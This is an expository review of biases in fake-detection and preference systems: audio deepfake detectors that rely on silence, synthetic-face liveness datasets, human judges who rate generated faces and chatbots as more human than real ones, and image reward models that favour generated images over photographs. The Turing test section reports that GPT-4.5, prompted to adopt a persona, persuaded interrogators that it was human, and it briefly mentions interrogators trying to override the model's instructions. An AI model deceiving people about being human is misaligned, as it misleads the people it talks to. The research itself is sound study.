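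They trained a simple classifier on silence measurements from the ASVspoof training set and tested it on ASVspoof and In-the-Wild. With a looser definition of how quiet a passage must be to count as silence, the EER was 18.8% on ASVspoof and 49.2% on In-the-Wild, which is no better than guessing. With a stricter definition, the figures were 23.4% and 58.4%. An EER above 50% suggests that fakes tended to score higher than genuine recordings, but only an EER above about 71% would prove that the fake scored higher in most pairs of one fake and one genuine recording.

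A detector that hears the whole recording can rely on other evidence. Elabid and Arar took WavLM, a general-purpose speech network, kept its weights fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. They trained and tested every classifier with and without the end silences. The EERs for one version of the layer-4 classifier were:

| Training recordings | Test recordings | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
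|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Whole | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Whole | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

On ASVspoof, trimming silence from only the test recordings multiplied this classifier's error by about five and raised the EER at every layer, by between 6.3 and 19.9 percentage points. The shortcut therefore affects modern detectors too. But an error of 7.75% is still far better than guessing, so this detector depended on silence much less than the 2021 networks did.

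On In-the-Wild, trimming the test recordings changed the EER of classifiers trained on whole recordings by at most 1.11 points at any layer, so the reversed silence cue had little effect on how they ranked recordings. An EER of 18.26% means that at most a third of genuine-fake pairs were in the wrong order, so this detector did not generally score fakes above genuine recordings. Trimming both training and test recordings seemed to lower the EER, although the drop to 15.08% at layer 4 could be due to the choice of speakers. Similar drops at several other layers were statistically significant.

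Trimming can also introduce a new difference between genuine and fake files. Elabid and Arar did not trim a file if doing so would have left less than half a second of sound. At their most aggressive setting, 4.70% of the genuine In-the-Wild files kept their silence under this rule, compared with 1.76% of the fakes.

Both teams trimmed silence from genuine and fake test recordings alike, so their results don't show how a detector would rank a genuine clip with its silence removed against a fake with silence added. That pairing is the most likely to produce an inversion.

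### Later speech datasets

The organisers of the 2021 challenge included hidden test sets with all non-speech passages removed. Elabid and Arar recount that the leading systems did worse on these sets, especially against text-to-speech.

The next edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (2024), changed the source of the genuine speech to recordings of more than 4,000 speakers made outside professional studios. The organisers also ran both genuine and fake speech through audio compression, which reduces the risk of a compression shortcut like the one in GenImage. Neither change guarantees that the two classes contain equal amounts of silence.

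Some researchers therefore still test on the older hidden sets, where models cannot use silence as a shortcut. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) trains its models on about 180,000 recordings from ASVspoof 5 and tests them on the hidden 2021 sets, ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild.

*Fake Speech Wild* (2025), a collection of 255 hours of speech from four social media platforms, notes that both real and AI voiceovers often have their silences cut out. A genuine voiceover edited this way has short silences like an ASVspoof fake, so a detector that relies on silence would probably reject it.

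### Generated faces labelled as live

The genuine recordings in ASVspoof come from real people, but the "live" faces in the dataset *SynthASpoof* are synthetic. Fang, Huber and Damer (2023) made 125,000 faces with the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA and kept 25,000 as the live examples, after software had removed most of the extreme poses and covered faces.

The team made the attacks by filming the same generated faces, 3,800 of them as printouts and all 25,000 on screens. The screen replays used three combinations of display and camera, which gave another 75,000 attacks. The team assumed that printing or replaying a picture leaves the same marks whether the face is real or generated. If so, a detector that learns those marks from generated faces should also catch attacks that use real ones.

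Privacy was the main reason for this design. EU data protection law strictly limits the use of biometric data, which it treats as a special category, as Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*. The creators of several large face datasets, including VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M, have withdrawn them over legal and ethical concerns. Generated faces also let researchers build much larger datasets. The four real datasets that Fang and colleagues used for testing each contain 35 to 55 people.

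On those real datasets, the team measured the half total error rate (HTER), the average of the false refusal rate (BPCER) and the accepted attack rate (APCER). A standard ResNet trained only on *SynthASpoof* averaged 26.96%, compared with 25.01% for the same network trained on one real dataset and tested on another. The team calls the results comparable, but the comparison is lenient because each real training set was so small. Later detectors trained on three of the four real datasets averaged HTERs below 10% on the fourth.

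The team reduced the average to 21.75% by blending statistics from real face images into the network's internal features during training. The real images don't need labels, but having to use them at all weakens the case for using generated faces to protect privacy.

### False refusals and inversions in the SynFacePAD competition

A competition the same year tested how far other teams could get with this training data. Fang, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *SynFacePAD 2023*, received 11 valid entries from eight teams, all trained on *SynthASpoof*. The organisers tested them on the same four real datasets. The company ID R&D won on average rank, with these results:

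| Test set | Genuine videos | AUC of the earlier ResNet | AUC of the winner | Winner's BPCER at 10% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 70 | 0.795 | 0.698 | 51.4% |
| CASIA-FASD | 150 | 0.620 | 0.752 | 57.3% |
| Replay-Attack | 200 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 10.5% |
| OULU-NPU | 1,980 | 0.715 | 0.940 | 18.8% |

Even with a threshold loose enough to accept a tenth of the attacks, the winner rejected 86 of the 150 genuine videos in CASIA-FASD and 36 of the 70 in MSU-MFSD. The target in the recent government trial was a BPCER of no more than 5%. The good results on Replay-Attack probably reflect its emphasis on replays, which also make up most of the training attacks. CASIA-FASD includes photographs with the eyes cut out, an attack missing from the training data.

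The winner ranked live faces above attacks in most pairs on all four datasets, but five of the 11 entries had an AUC below 0.5 on at least one dataset. An anonymous entry was below 0.5 on all four, with values from 0.200 to 0.400. The organisers suspect overfitting, though they had no description of the system. Swapped output labels could produce the same pattern.

Swapped labels are a less likely explanation for hdaFVPAD, which combined hand-designed texture measurements with a simple classifier and used generated faces as its live training examples. Its AUC was 0.665 on OULU-NPU and 0.521 on Replay-Attack, but 0.320 on MSU-MFSD and 0.220 on CASIA-FASD. On CASIA-FASD, it scored the attack above the live face in 78% of pairs.

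The generated faces may not have caused the reversal, however. No entrant submitted a second version trained on real faces, and other entries trained on the same data did not show the reversal. One possible contributor is that every attack in *SynthASpoof* had passed through a camera, while the live examples were files straight from the generator. A detector could therefore treat signs of camera capture as evidence of an attack. Real users' faces also pass through a camera, so that detector would lower their scores too. This could help explain the false refusals, but it would not by itself make attacks score above live faces, because both would carry those signs.

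### Whether such a detector would accept a generated face

*SynthASpoof* labels 25,000 generated faces as live, so training on it does not teach a detector to reject a face for being generated. If an attacker holds up a phone showing one of these faces to the camera, the detector may still detect the screen, as it was trained to do. But in an injection attack, which bypasses the camera, the detector would receive a file much like its live training examples and would probably accept it.

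The detector might even score a generated face above a real one. Printing or replaying a picture tends to blur the fine traces that a generator leaves, so those traces are probably stronger in the live class than among the attacks. The detector could therefore learn to treat these traces, which real faces lack, as evidence that a face is live.

All of this is inference from the training data. *SynthASpoof* and the competition tested only real faces and prints or replays of real faces, so neither measured how a generated file would score. Fang and colleagues found that their network represented generated and real faces differently, but this does not show which it would score higher.

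Other researchers label generated images the opposite way. Boutros and colleagues list generated faces both as useful training data and as a means of attack, such as deepfakes or passport photos that blend two people so that both can use the document. *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (Mitcheff, Tinsley and Czajka, 2024) reports that an earlier team tried generated irises both as authentic samples and as attacks, and that each choice improved its detector's performance on new data.

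Mitcheff and colleagues generated synthetic images of both plain irises and irises behind patterned contact lenses, which can hide a person's identity. Both classes are synthetic, so being synthetic does not by itself mark an image as live. Detectors trained on these images had average AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on real irises, compared with 0.97 for detectors trained on the same number of real images.

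The classes may still differ in other ways. The real images used to generate the plain irises came from one model of sensor, and those used to generate the irises with contact lenses came from two others. The generators may have reproduced the differences between sensors, which would give the detector a new shortcut.

Generated training data does not guarantee privacy either, because the generator learns from pictures of real people. Mitcheff and colleagues generated 10,000 images of plain irises and kept 4,167, after discarding any that iris-matching software could not process or linked to a real person in the generator's training set. The faces in *SynthASpoof* also came from a generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, trained on photographs of real faces.

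### Image quality in face anti-spoofing

Even datasets of real faces differ in sharpness, resolution and noise, so a detector can mistake picture quality for evidence of an attack. *DiffFAS* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the differences between datasets into quality, which software can measure, and style, such as colour and texture.

To deal with quality, they change how much the detector learns from each training image. A program called BRISQUE estimates quality from the picture alone, with lower scores for better images. The researchers compare each score b with the other images in the same training batch:

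r = (batch average − b) / (3 × batch standard deviation)

They limit r to roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so it is positive for images that are better than average. During training, the network represents each image as a direction, and θ is the angle between that direction and the one for the correct class. A smaller angle means a better match. The usual training score is cos θ, which Ge and colleagues replace with

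cos(θ − s·r) − s·(1 + r)

where s controls the strength of the adjustment. As training progresses, this demands a closer match for good images than for poor ones. The aim is to learn the marks of an attack where they are clearly visible, without memorising the blur of poor images.

To deal with style, a diffusion model turns photographs of live faces into new attack images. Because these images are labelled "attack", a detector might learn to treat the diffusion model's traces as signs of forgery, which is the reverse of the risk in *SynthASpoof*.

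Ge and colleagues tested each part separately by training on two real datasets and testing on a third:

| Training method | HTER on CASIA | HTER on OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.57% | 24.16% |
| Generated attacks only | 16.91% | 18.02% |
| Quality adjustment only | 15.50% | 16.99% |
| Both | 15.06% | 16.19% |

The AUCs improved too. On CASIA, the quality adjustment alone raised the AUC from 0.837 to 0.925. The adjustment improved the ranking less when the detector was already accurate. In a test with three training datasets and generated attacks, it lowered the HTER from 7.71% to 5.90% but raised the AUC only from 0.9805 to 0.9810.

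One version of the method, trained on the three other datasets and tested on OULU-NPU, had an HTER of 12.38%, worse than an existing method's 10.00%. Ge and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of high-quality training images.

These results show that image quality interferes with liveness detection. They do not show whether degraded live examples lead a detector to prefer attacks, because Ge and colleagues did not compare the scores of poor live images with those of sharp attacks.

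### Generated faces that detectors miss

Synthetic face detectors, which are separate from liveness checks, miss some kinds of generated faces more often than others. Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) tested five such detectors in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*. They used StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion to generate faces with every combination of 25 attributes, such as hair colour, age and make-up, so that they could compare how often a detector caught faces that differed in only one of these attributes.

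The detectors tended to miss generated men more often than generated women, and the effect was statistically significant in four of the ten combinations of detector and generator. Blond hair also had a significant effect in several combinations. In one example, many generated blond faces passed as real, while black-haired ones were more likely to be caught. The share of fakes caught differed between groups by up to about five percentage points.

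Lamsaf and colleagues conclude that imbalances in the training data are not the cause, because they found no strong positive correlation between how common an attribute was in training and how often detectors caught faces with it. But for fakes from Stable Diffusion, the correlation was −0.93 for one detector, −0.81 for another and 0.64 for a third. The first two detectors were therefore worse at catching fakes with attributes that were common in training. The sign varies too much for a single explanation, but with correlations this strong, the training data can't be ruled out.

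A higher miss rate for generated men does not show that they outscore real men. If a detector raises the authenticity scores of all male faces, real or generated, by the same amount, the ranking among men stays the same, but a generated man may outscore a real woman. Lamsaf and colleagues found that many of the same attributes affected the detectors' results on real photographs, but did not compare the scores of real and generated faces in pairs.

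## People who judge generated faces and chatbots more human than humans

People act as verifiers when they decide whether a profile photo shows a real person or a stranger in a chat is human. Psychologists have tested both decisions on genuine items as well as fakes, so some of their experiments can show whether people rate fakes as more human than genuine items or merely fail to spot them.

### Chance-level performance and a preference for fakes

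Like software, people can accept many fakes without preferring them. Viewers who call 70% of generated faces human may also call 70% of real faces human, in which case they are guessing with a bias toward "human".

Psychologists remove the general leaning with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of real faces called human) − z(share of generated faces called human)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means viewers can't tell the two kinds of face apart. A negative d′ means they can, but label them the wrong way round. If viewers' impressions of both kinds of face follow normal curves with the same spread, the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z.

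In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then said which they thought it was. They judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which is close to chance, but they judged real people human 67% of the time, so they did not favor the machine. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a failure to tell fakes apart, which is weaker than a preference for them.

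### White faces from StyleGAN2

In the best-known face experiment, Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed 315 people a set of 128 faces, some real and some made by the image generator StyleGAN2. Participants at first appeared to be guessing, as their average accuracy was 48.2%, according to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026).

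In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data by race and found a strong preference for generated White faces that did not show in the average. Viewers called 69.5% of the generated White faces human, but only 52.2% of the real ones. For all other faces, they called 50.5% of the generated faces and 51.3% of the real ones human. The d′ for White faces was −0.59, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.34 if the normal-curve assumption holds.

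Miller and colleagues then repeated the test with 124 White US residents, using only the White faces. Each person saw 50 generated and 50 real faces of one sex, with no time limit. They called 65.9% of the generated faces human and 51.1% of the real ones. The d′ was −0.49, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.36, so a generated face would outscore a real one in almost two-thirds of pairs. Four of the five faces they most often called human were generated, and four of the five they most often called AI were real.

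Viewers who misjudged more generated faces tended to be more confident in their judgments of those faces, with a correlation of 0.39. The best performer reached only 80% accuracy.

The choice of images may have made the fakes seem more human. Nightingale and Farid had discarded generated faces with obvious faults and chosen real photographs that matched the remaining ones in pose, expression and similar features. Miller and colleagues reply that people who use fake faces online also discard the bad ones. They add that faces of every race were screened the same way, so the screening can't explain why only White faces showed the effect. They suspect the cause is the generator's training data, about 69% of which showed White people. Nobody has tested this by training the same generator on a racially balanced set of faces.

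### Facial attributes and averageness

To find out what misled viewers, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the 200 faces. Each person rated one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or familiarity, without knowing that some faces were generated. For each attribute, the researchers then compared how it differed between real and generated faces with how it influenced the earlier viewers' verdicts.

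Generated faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and viewers mistook all three attributes for signs of a human. Proportion had by far the largest effect. Viewers correctly took symmetry, attractiveness and consistent lighting as signs of AI, but these cues were too weak to compensate.

The researchers had predicted much of this from face-space theory, which treats every face as a point in a space with the average face at its centre. Most human faces lie near the centre, and a few distinctive ones far out. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training photographs, so its faces should cluster around the centre more tightly than real ones. Raters did find the generated faces more average, meaning less likely to stand out in a crowd.

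However, viewers did not use averageness when they judged the faces, so it can explain the effect only indirectly, through related attributes such as familiarity. The total effect of a face being real was −0.41 on a standardised scale, and −0.22 remained after the researchers accounted for the 14 attributes. On these figures, the attributes' net contribution is slightly less than half of the effect, although Miller and colleagues write that they explain most of it.

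Viewers had an idea of what a typical person looks like, and the generated faces fitted it better than many real faces did. Poor photographs of real people do not seem to be why viewers judged the generated faces more human. Picture quality differed between the real and generated faces, but viewers did not rely on it, and no one had trained them on degraded photographs.

### Face experiments from 2025 and 2026

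Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the effect. Sulimani and colleagues tested 54 people using only White faces, which should have made the effect more likely. They took their fakes from a commercial website, Generated Photos, then cropped every picture to the inner face and converted it to greyscale. Participants were right about 65% of the time for both real and generated faces and did not favour either answer.

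In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 participants 20 real faces and 20 generated by Adobe Firefly, each for 2.75 seconds. Participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly. Firefly is a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, while StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of model.

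| Viewers | Fakes | Real faces called human | Generated faces called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | StyleGAN2, White | 52.2% | 69.5% |
| 315 (same people) | StyleGAN2, other races | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| 124 | StyleGAN2, White | 51.1% | 65.9% |
| 54 | Generated Photos, White | 64.7% | 35.1% |
| 172 | Adobe Firefly, mixed races | 73.6% | 42.7% |

The last row converts the published percentages, which are shares of all trials, into shares of each kind of face.

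These experiments changed several things at once, so they can't show why the preference disappeared. Sulimani and colleagues removed hair and colour, and their participants had already seen each face in two earlier tasks. Ivory and colleagues first showed participants labelled examples of both kinds and did not report results for White faces separately. The generator may matter most, because raters in Ivory and colleagues' experiment found the Firefly faces slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the opposite of what raters had found for StyleGAN2. People who said they used smooth skin as a clue were also more accurate.

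Two studies of super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, fit the earlier results better. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* describes an experiment from November 2025, published as *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Typical viewers did worse than chance and took most of the generated faces for real. Super-recognisers performed at chance, and five minutes of training on common rendering errors helped considerably. The news report omits the share of real faces that viewers accepted, so it does not show how large any preference was.

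In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a motivated comparison group of 89 people by 7% at spotting generated faces. They also found that generated faces were more average than real ones. But according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the groups overlapped substantially, and some ordinary viewers beat super-recognisers.

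Studies have not found this effect with voices. Ivory and colleagues also played their participants recordings of real speakers and computer-made clones. The participants called about 56% of the real voices and 49% of the clones human. A 2025 study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, did not find the effect either.

### GPT-4.5 in the three-party Turing test

In Alan Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which one is the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the person. Each game compares one fake with one genuine item, so the win rate directly measures the share of inverted pairs, in which the fake is ranked above the genuine item.

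Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and first released the results in 2025. Participants took turns as interrogator and as human witness. Each game lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. The machines included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. Across 1,023 games, the win rates were:

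| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Online workers also picked Llama with the same prompt significantly more often than the real person, but undergraduates' choices were consistent with guessing.

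Both versions of the prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the game's instructions and recent news. The persona version added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This addition raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%.

Jones and Bergen attribute the result to the interrogators' expectations. Interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of how people and AI write, so they may choose a machine over a real person because it fits their idea of a person better or doesn't fit their idea of an AI. The reasons interrogators gave support this account. They mentioned writing style, such as a typo, most often, in 27% of reasons. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators did best when they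 typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did so.

Jones and Bergen picked the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, while the human witnesses appeared as themselves. They acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 by also playing an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The experiment therefore compares a coached chatbot with uncoached people, which is also the comparison someone would face if a fraudster ran the chatbot.

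The five-minute limit was not the main reason for the machines' success. In a repeat with 205 online workers, every game lasted 15 minutes. The researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), only marginally above chance after statistical correction. Llama won 56%, which did not differ significantly from chance. The evidence for a preference is therefore weaker in the longer games, but the repeat cannot show whether the extra time helped interrogators, because the model also changed.

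### Colloquial Finnish as a misleading cue

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a chatbot to do worse in Finnish, because models are trained on less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs sharply from the written standard. They had 36 judges question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 at the same time. To limit their own influence on the outcome, they had the model write its own role prompt, which instructed it to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, like someone typing quickly on a phone.

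In their final verdicts, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided, which is no better than chance and shows no overall preference. But the judges made a strong error in one direction in their comments on individual answers. In 23 rounds, they cited colloquial language as the reason for their choice, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

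Colloquial language misled judges who took it as a sign of a human. Segersven and Henttonen note that language was the most reliable clue in earlier games, where people tried to pass as members of another social group. Here the model had instructions to write casually, and the human often wrote more formally. Judges were right more often than wrong when they asked about the respondents' experiences or tested known weaknesses of chatbots, which brought the overall result back to chance. The 23 rounds came from only 16 judges, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

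In two other experiments from 2026, people made mistakes but showed no preference for fakes. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions, where participants sometimes mistook models for people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues with 73% accuracy. Nine AI models averaged only 45% on the same task, but several called most dialogues human, which can happen without a preference for fakes.

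### Expert ratings of scientific images

Experts might be expected to resist convincing fakes, and one small check appears to suggest otherwise. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a benchmark of AI-generated scientific images, such as microscope pictures and charts. To check that the images resembled real fraud, they mixed some of them with images from real misconduct cases. Five experts rated 200 images without knowing where each came from, on a scale from 1 to 5:

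| Criterion | Synthetic images | Images from misconduct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Visual realism | 4.21 ± 0.56 | 3.86 ± 0.52 |
| Structural plausibility | 4.09 ± 0.50 | 3.98 ± 0.47 |
| Resemblance to known misconduct | 4.15 ± 0.63 | 4.18 ± 0.60 |
| Overall credibility | 4.19 ± 0.58 | 4.05 ± 0.54 |

The ratings overlap heavily. If the realism ratings follow normal curves and the ± figures describe the spread between images, a synthetic image would get the higher rating in about 68% of pairs. The differences on the other criteria are even smaller.

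The comparison probably contains no genuine images. Zhang and colleagues describe collecting only three misconduct cases, two from retracted papers and one from a paper under public discussion, and all three involved AI-generated pictures. The experts therefore seem to have rated new fakes as somewhat more realistic than older ones. The researchers used the ratings to validate their dataset, and concluded only that the synthetic images were comparable to real misconduct. The check does not measure whether experts prefer fakes to genuine scientific images.

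### Machines trained on human labels

A model trained on people's labels learns nothing useful about authenticity if those people judge at chance, but if they prefer fakes, it learns to score fakes above genuine items. For example, a preference model trained on the games that GPT-4.5 played using the persona would fit them best, on average, by scoring the chatbot about one point above the person.

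Collecting more labels would not correct this. Suppose 11 people label each White face from Miller and colleagues' experiment, and the majority decides. If people called every face human at the average rate for its kind and judged independently, the majority would call a generated face human about 87% of the time and a real face about 53% of the time. Voting reduces random mistakes, so a mistake that most labellers share appears more consistently in the results. Image preference models and reward models also learn from human choices, though the people choosing usually pick the item they like better, not the one they think is genuine.

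What a classifier learns from the face ratings depends heavily on the labels used to train it. When Miller and colleagues used the 14 attributes to predict viewers' verdicts, good proportions were the strongest predictor of a "human" verdict. A classifier trained on those verdicts would learn the same rule, even though the generated faces were better proportioned than the real ones. The researchers also trained a classifier on the same ratings with the true labels. On faces held out from training, it correctly identified 93 of the 100 generated faces and 95 of the 100 real ones. However, all the fakes came from StyleGAN2, so the classifier might fail on newer generators whose faces differ from real ones in other ways.

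## Image preference models trained on few good photographs

Image preference models are trained mostly on generated pictures, so they have learned little about photographs. Training a generator to score well with such a model could therefore make its images less realistic.

### What the models learn from

PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are widely used models of this kind. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices made in a web application. Users typed a prompt, saw two generated images and selected the one they preferred (*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). ImageReward and HPSv2 were trained on the choices of paid annotators.

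All three start from a network that links pictures with text. HPSv2 and PickScore use CLIP, which turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions if the two match. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, define the HPSv2 score as

score = 100 × cos(angle between the image vector and the prompt vector)

Training fits an image preference model's score to human choices with a form of the Bradley–Terry model, so the score reflects both how well an image matches the prompt and how attractive people find it.

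The simplest way to use such a score is to generate many images and keep the one that scores highest. *ImageReward* (2023) reports that, in tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, people preferred the highest-scoring of 64 images to an ordinary output in 72% of comparisons using PickScore and 73% using ImageReward.

Engineers can also change the generator itself. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) adjusts the generator's weights in whatever direction raises the score. Reinforcement learning, the more common approach in recent work, has the generator make a group of images for one prompt and computes an advantage for each:

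advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes images with a positive advantage more likely. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the generator can come to regularly produce anything the preference model overvalues.

### Photographs in the training data

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, argue that earlier datasets lacked good photographs that could show what the best images look like. Their own dataset, HPDv3, was meant to fill that gap:

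| Dataset | Model trained on it | Comparisons | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | ImageReward | 137,000 | None |
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | 584,000 | None |
| HPDv2 | HPSv2 | 798,000 | 28,272 |
| HPDv3 | HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 57,759 |

The photographs in HPDv2 come from COCO Captions, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and Ma and colleagues class them as low-quality. In the training set, 28,172 groups each contained one photograph and three generated images. This gives about 84,500 comparisons between a photograph and a fake, or 13% of all training comparisons.

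For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues collected about five million images from the internet, mostly photographs. They wanted to choose the best with an aesthetic predictor, a program that rates how attractive a picture is. The usual open-source predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they retrained it on 20,000 annotated images. They discarded images that scored below 4.0 and kept roughly the top tenth of each category, such as animals or food.

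A vision-language model then wrote a caption for each photograph, and several generators used the caption to make competing images with the same aspect ratio. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. To qualify, each had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The training data combined the pairs that had a confidence level of at least 95% with choices from Midjourney users and parts of the older datasets.

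### What the accuracy figures show

On the HPDv3 test set, HPSv3 predicted people's choices correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2 and 65.6% for PickScore. HPSv3 also uses a much larger network, Qwen2-VL, so the data may not be the reason. Ma and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

| Model | Network | Training data | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | ImageRewardDB | 74.0% | 58.6% |
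| PickScore | CLIP | Pick-a-Pic | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | HPDv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| New data only | CLIP | HPSv3's mixture | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| New network only | Qwen2-VL | HPDv2 | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | HPSv3's mixture | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Training CLIP on the new data, HPDv3, did not improve on HPSv2. Changing only the network added about one percentage point, while changing both the network and the data added more than 11. A shortage of good photographs therefore can't fully explain why the older models did badly. The gain from the new data may not come from photographs either, because HPDv3 also added images from recent generators such as FLUX. HPSv3 also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data as the test.

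These percentages cover all pairs, including those in which both images were generated, so they do not measure how often a model scored a fake above a photograph.

### Scores for photographs and for generated images

Neither the HPSv2 paper nor the HPSv3 paper reports average scores for photographs and generated images with the same captions. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested HPSv2 on pairs of a COCO photograph and a generated image. Its agreement with people's choices ranged from 74% for DALL·E 2 images to 96% for GLIDE images, but they do not report whether people chose the photograph or the generated image.

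Wu and colleagues found that annotators agree more when two sources differ greatly in quality. When annotators compared a photograph with a generated image, they agreed most often (90%) if the image came from GLIDE, the lowest-scoring generator in the paper's ranking, and least often (66% to 67%) if it came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 or DALL·E 2, which were among the better ones. If people had ranked the photographs at the bottom, they should have agreed least about GLIDE and more about the better generators. They probably liked the photographs better than GLIDE's images, and HPSv2 probably ranked them the same way. Today's generators are far better, so it is plausible that HPSv2 and PickScore generally score fakes above ordinary photographs, but this has not been measured.

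In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) directly compared HPSv3's scores for unusual photographs and generated images. They selected 2,928 deliberately unpolished photographs from AVA, a dataset drawn from photography websites. The photographs had effects such as motion blur, heavy grain or extreme exposure. A language model wrote two captions for each, one describing content and style and the other only content. An image generator, Z-Image Turbo, made a clean image from the content-only caption. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against the caption that included style, which only the photograph fully matched.

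The generated image scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was largest, at 13.2 points, for photographs that imitated the decay of old film and similar media. If we ignore HPSv3's uncertainty estimates, a 5.90-point lead corresponds to a predicted preference of more than 99% for the generated image. An AUC can't be calculated from an average gap, but a gap this wide makes it likely that the generated image scored higher in most pairs.

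HPSv3, which trained on more and better photographs than the other models, still scored fakes above photographs that Guo and colleagues had chosen for their lack of polish. This result does not show how it would score a sharp, well-lit photograph against a generated image of the same scene. The model may favour polish regardless of whether an image is real, as in Setting A of the worked example.

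A second test supports this reading, because both images in each pair were generated. One followed a prompt that asked for an unconventional look, and the other followed an ordinary prompt for the same scene. Each preference model had to pick the image that better matched the unconventional prompt:

| Model | Correct choices | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 91.3% | 0.810 |
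| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

HPSv3 gave the conventional image the higher score in about 62% of pairs, even though that image ignored part of the request. PickScore, whose training data included no photographs, did much better. A separate language model supplied the correct answers, but its ratings agreed well with human ones.

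Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real paintings, which averaged 5.86. Nine of the 11 generators in Ma and colleagues' benchmark scored higher. The comparison is loose because the paintings and generated images had different prompts.

### Selection for beauty and labels for preference

The way Ma and colleagues chose their photographs makes it harder to judge the effect of good training examples. They used an aesthetic predictor to select the photographs in HPDv3, which are therefore far more attractive than a typical snapshot. When one of them is preferred to a generated image, HPSv3 can learn to favor beautiful pictures without learning what makes a picture real. The captions may also have given the photographs an advantage, since each describes an existing photograph and the generators had only the text to work from.

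To separate these effects, someone would have to train a version of HPSv3 on randomly chosen photographs, and nobody has reported doing so. Guo and colleagues add that keeping only the pairs annotators agreed on removes the disagreements that would show unusual tastes.

A separate problem is that the labels record preference, not authenticity. Annotators for HPDv3 chose the image they preferred after weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and how well it matched the text. Wu and colleagues told their annotators that all the images came from AI models, although some were photographs, and instructed them to rank an attractive, well-made image above a blurry or distorted one that matched the prompt better.

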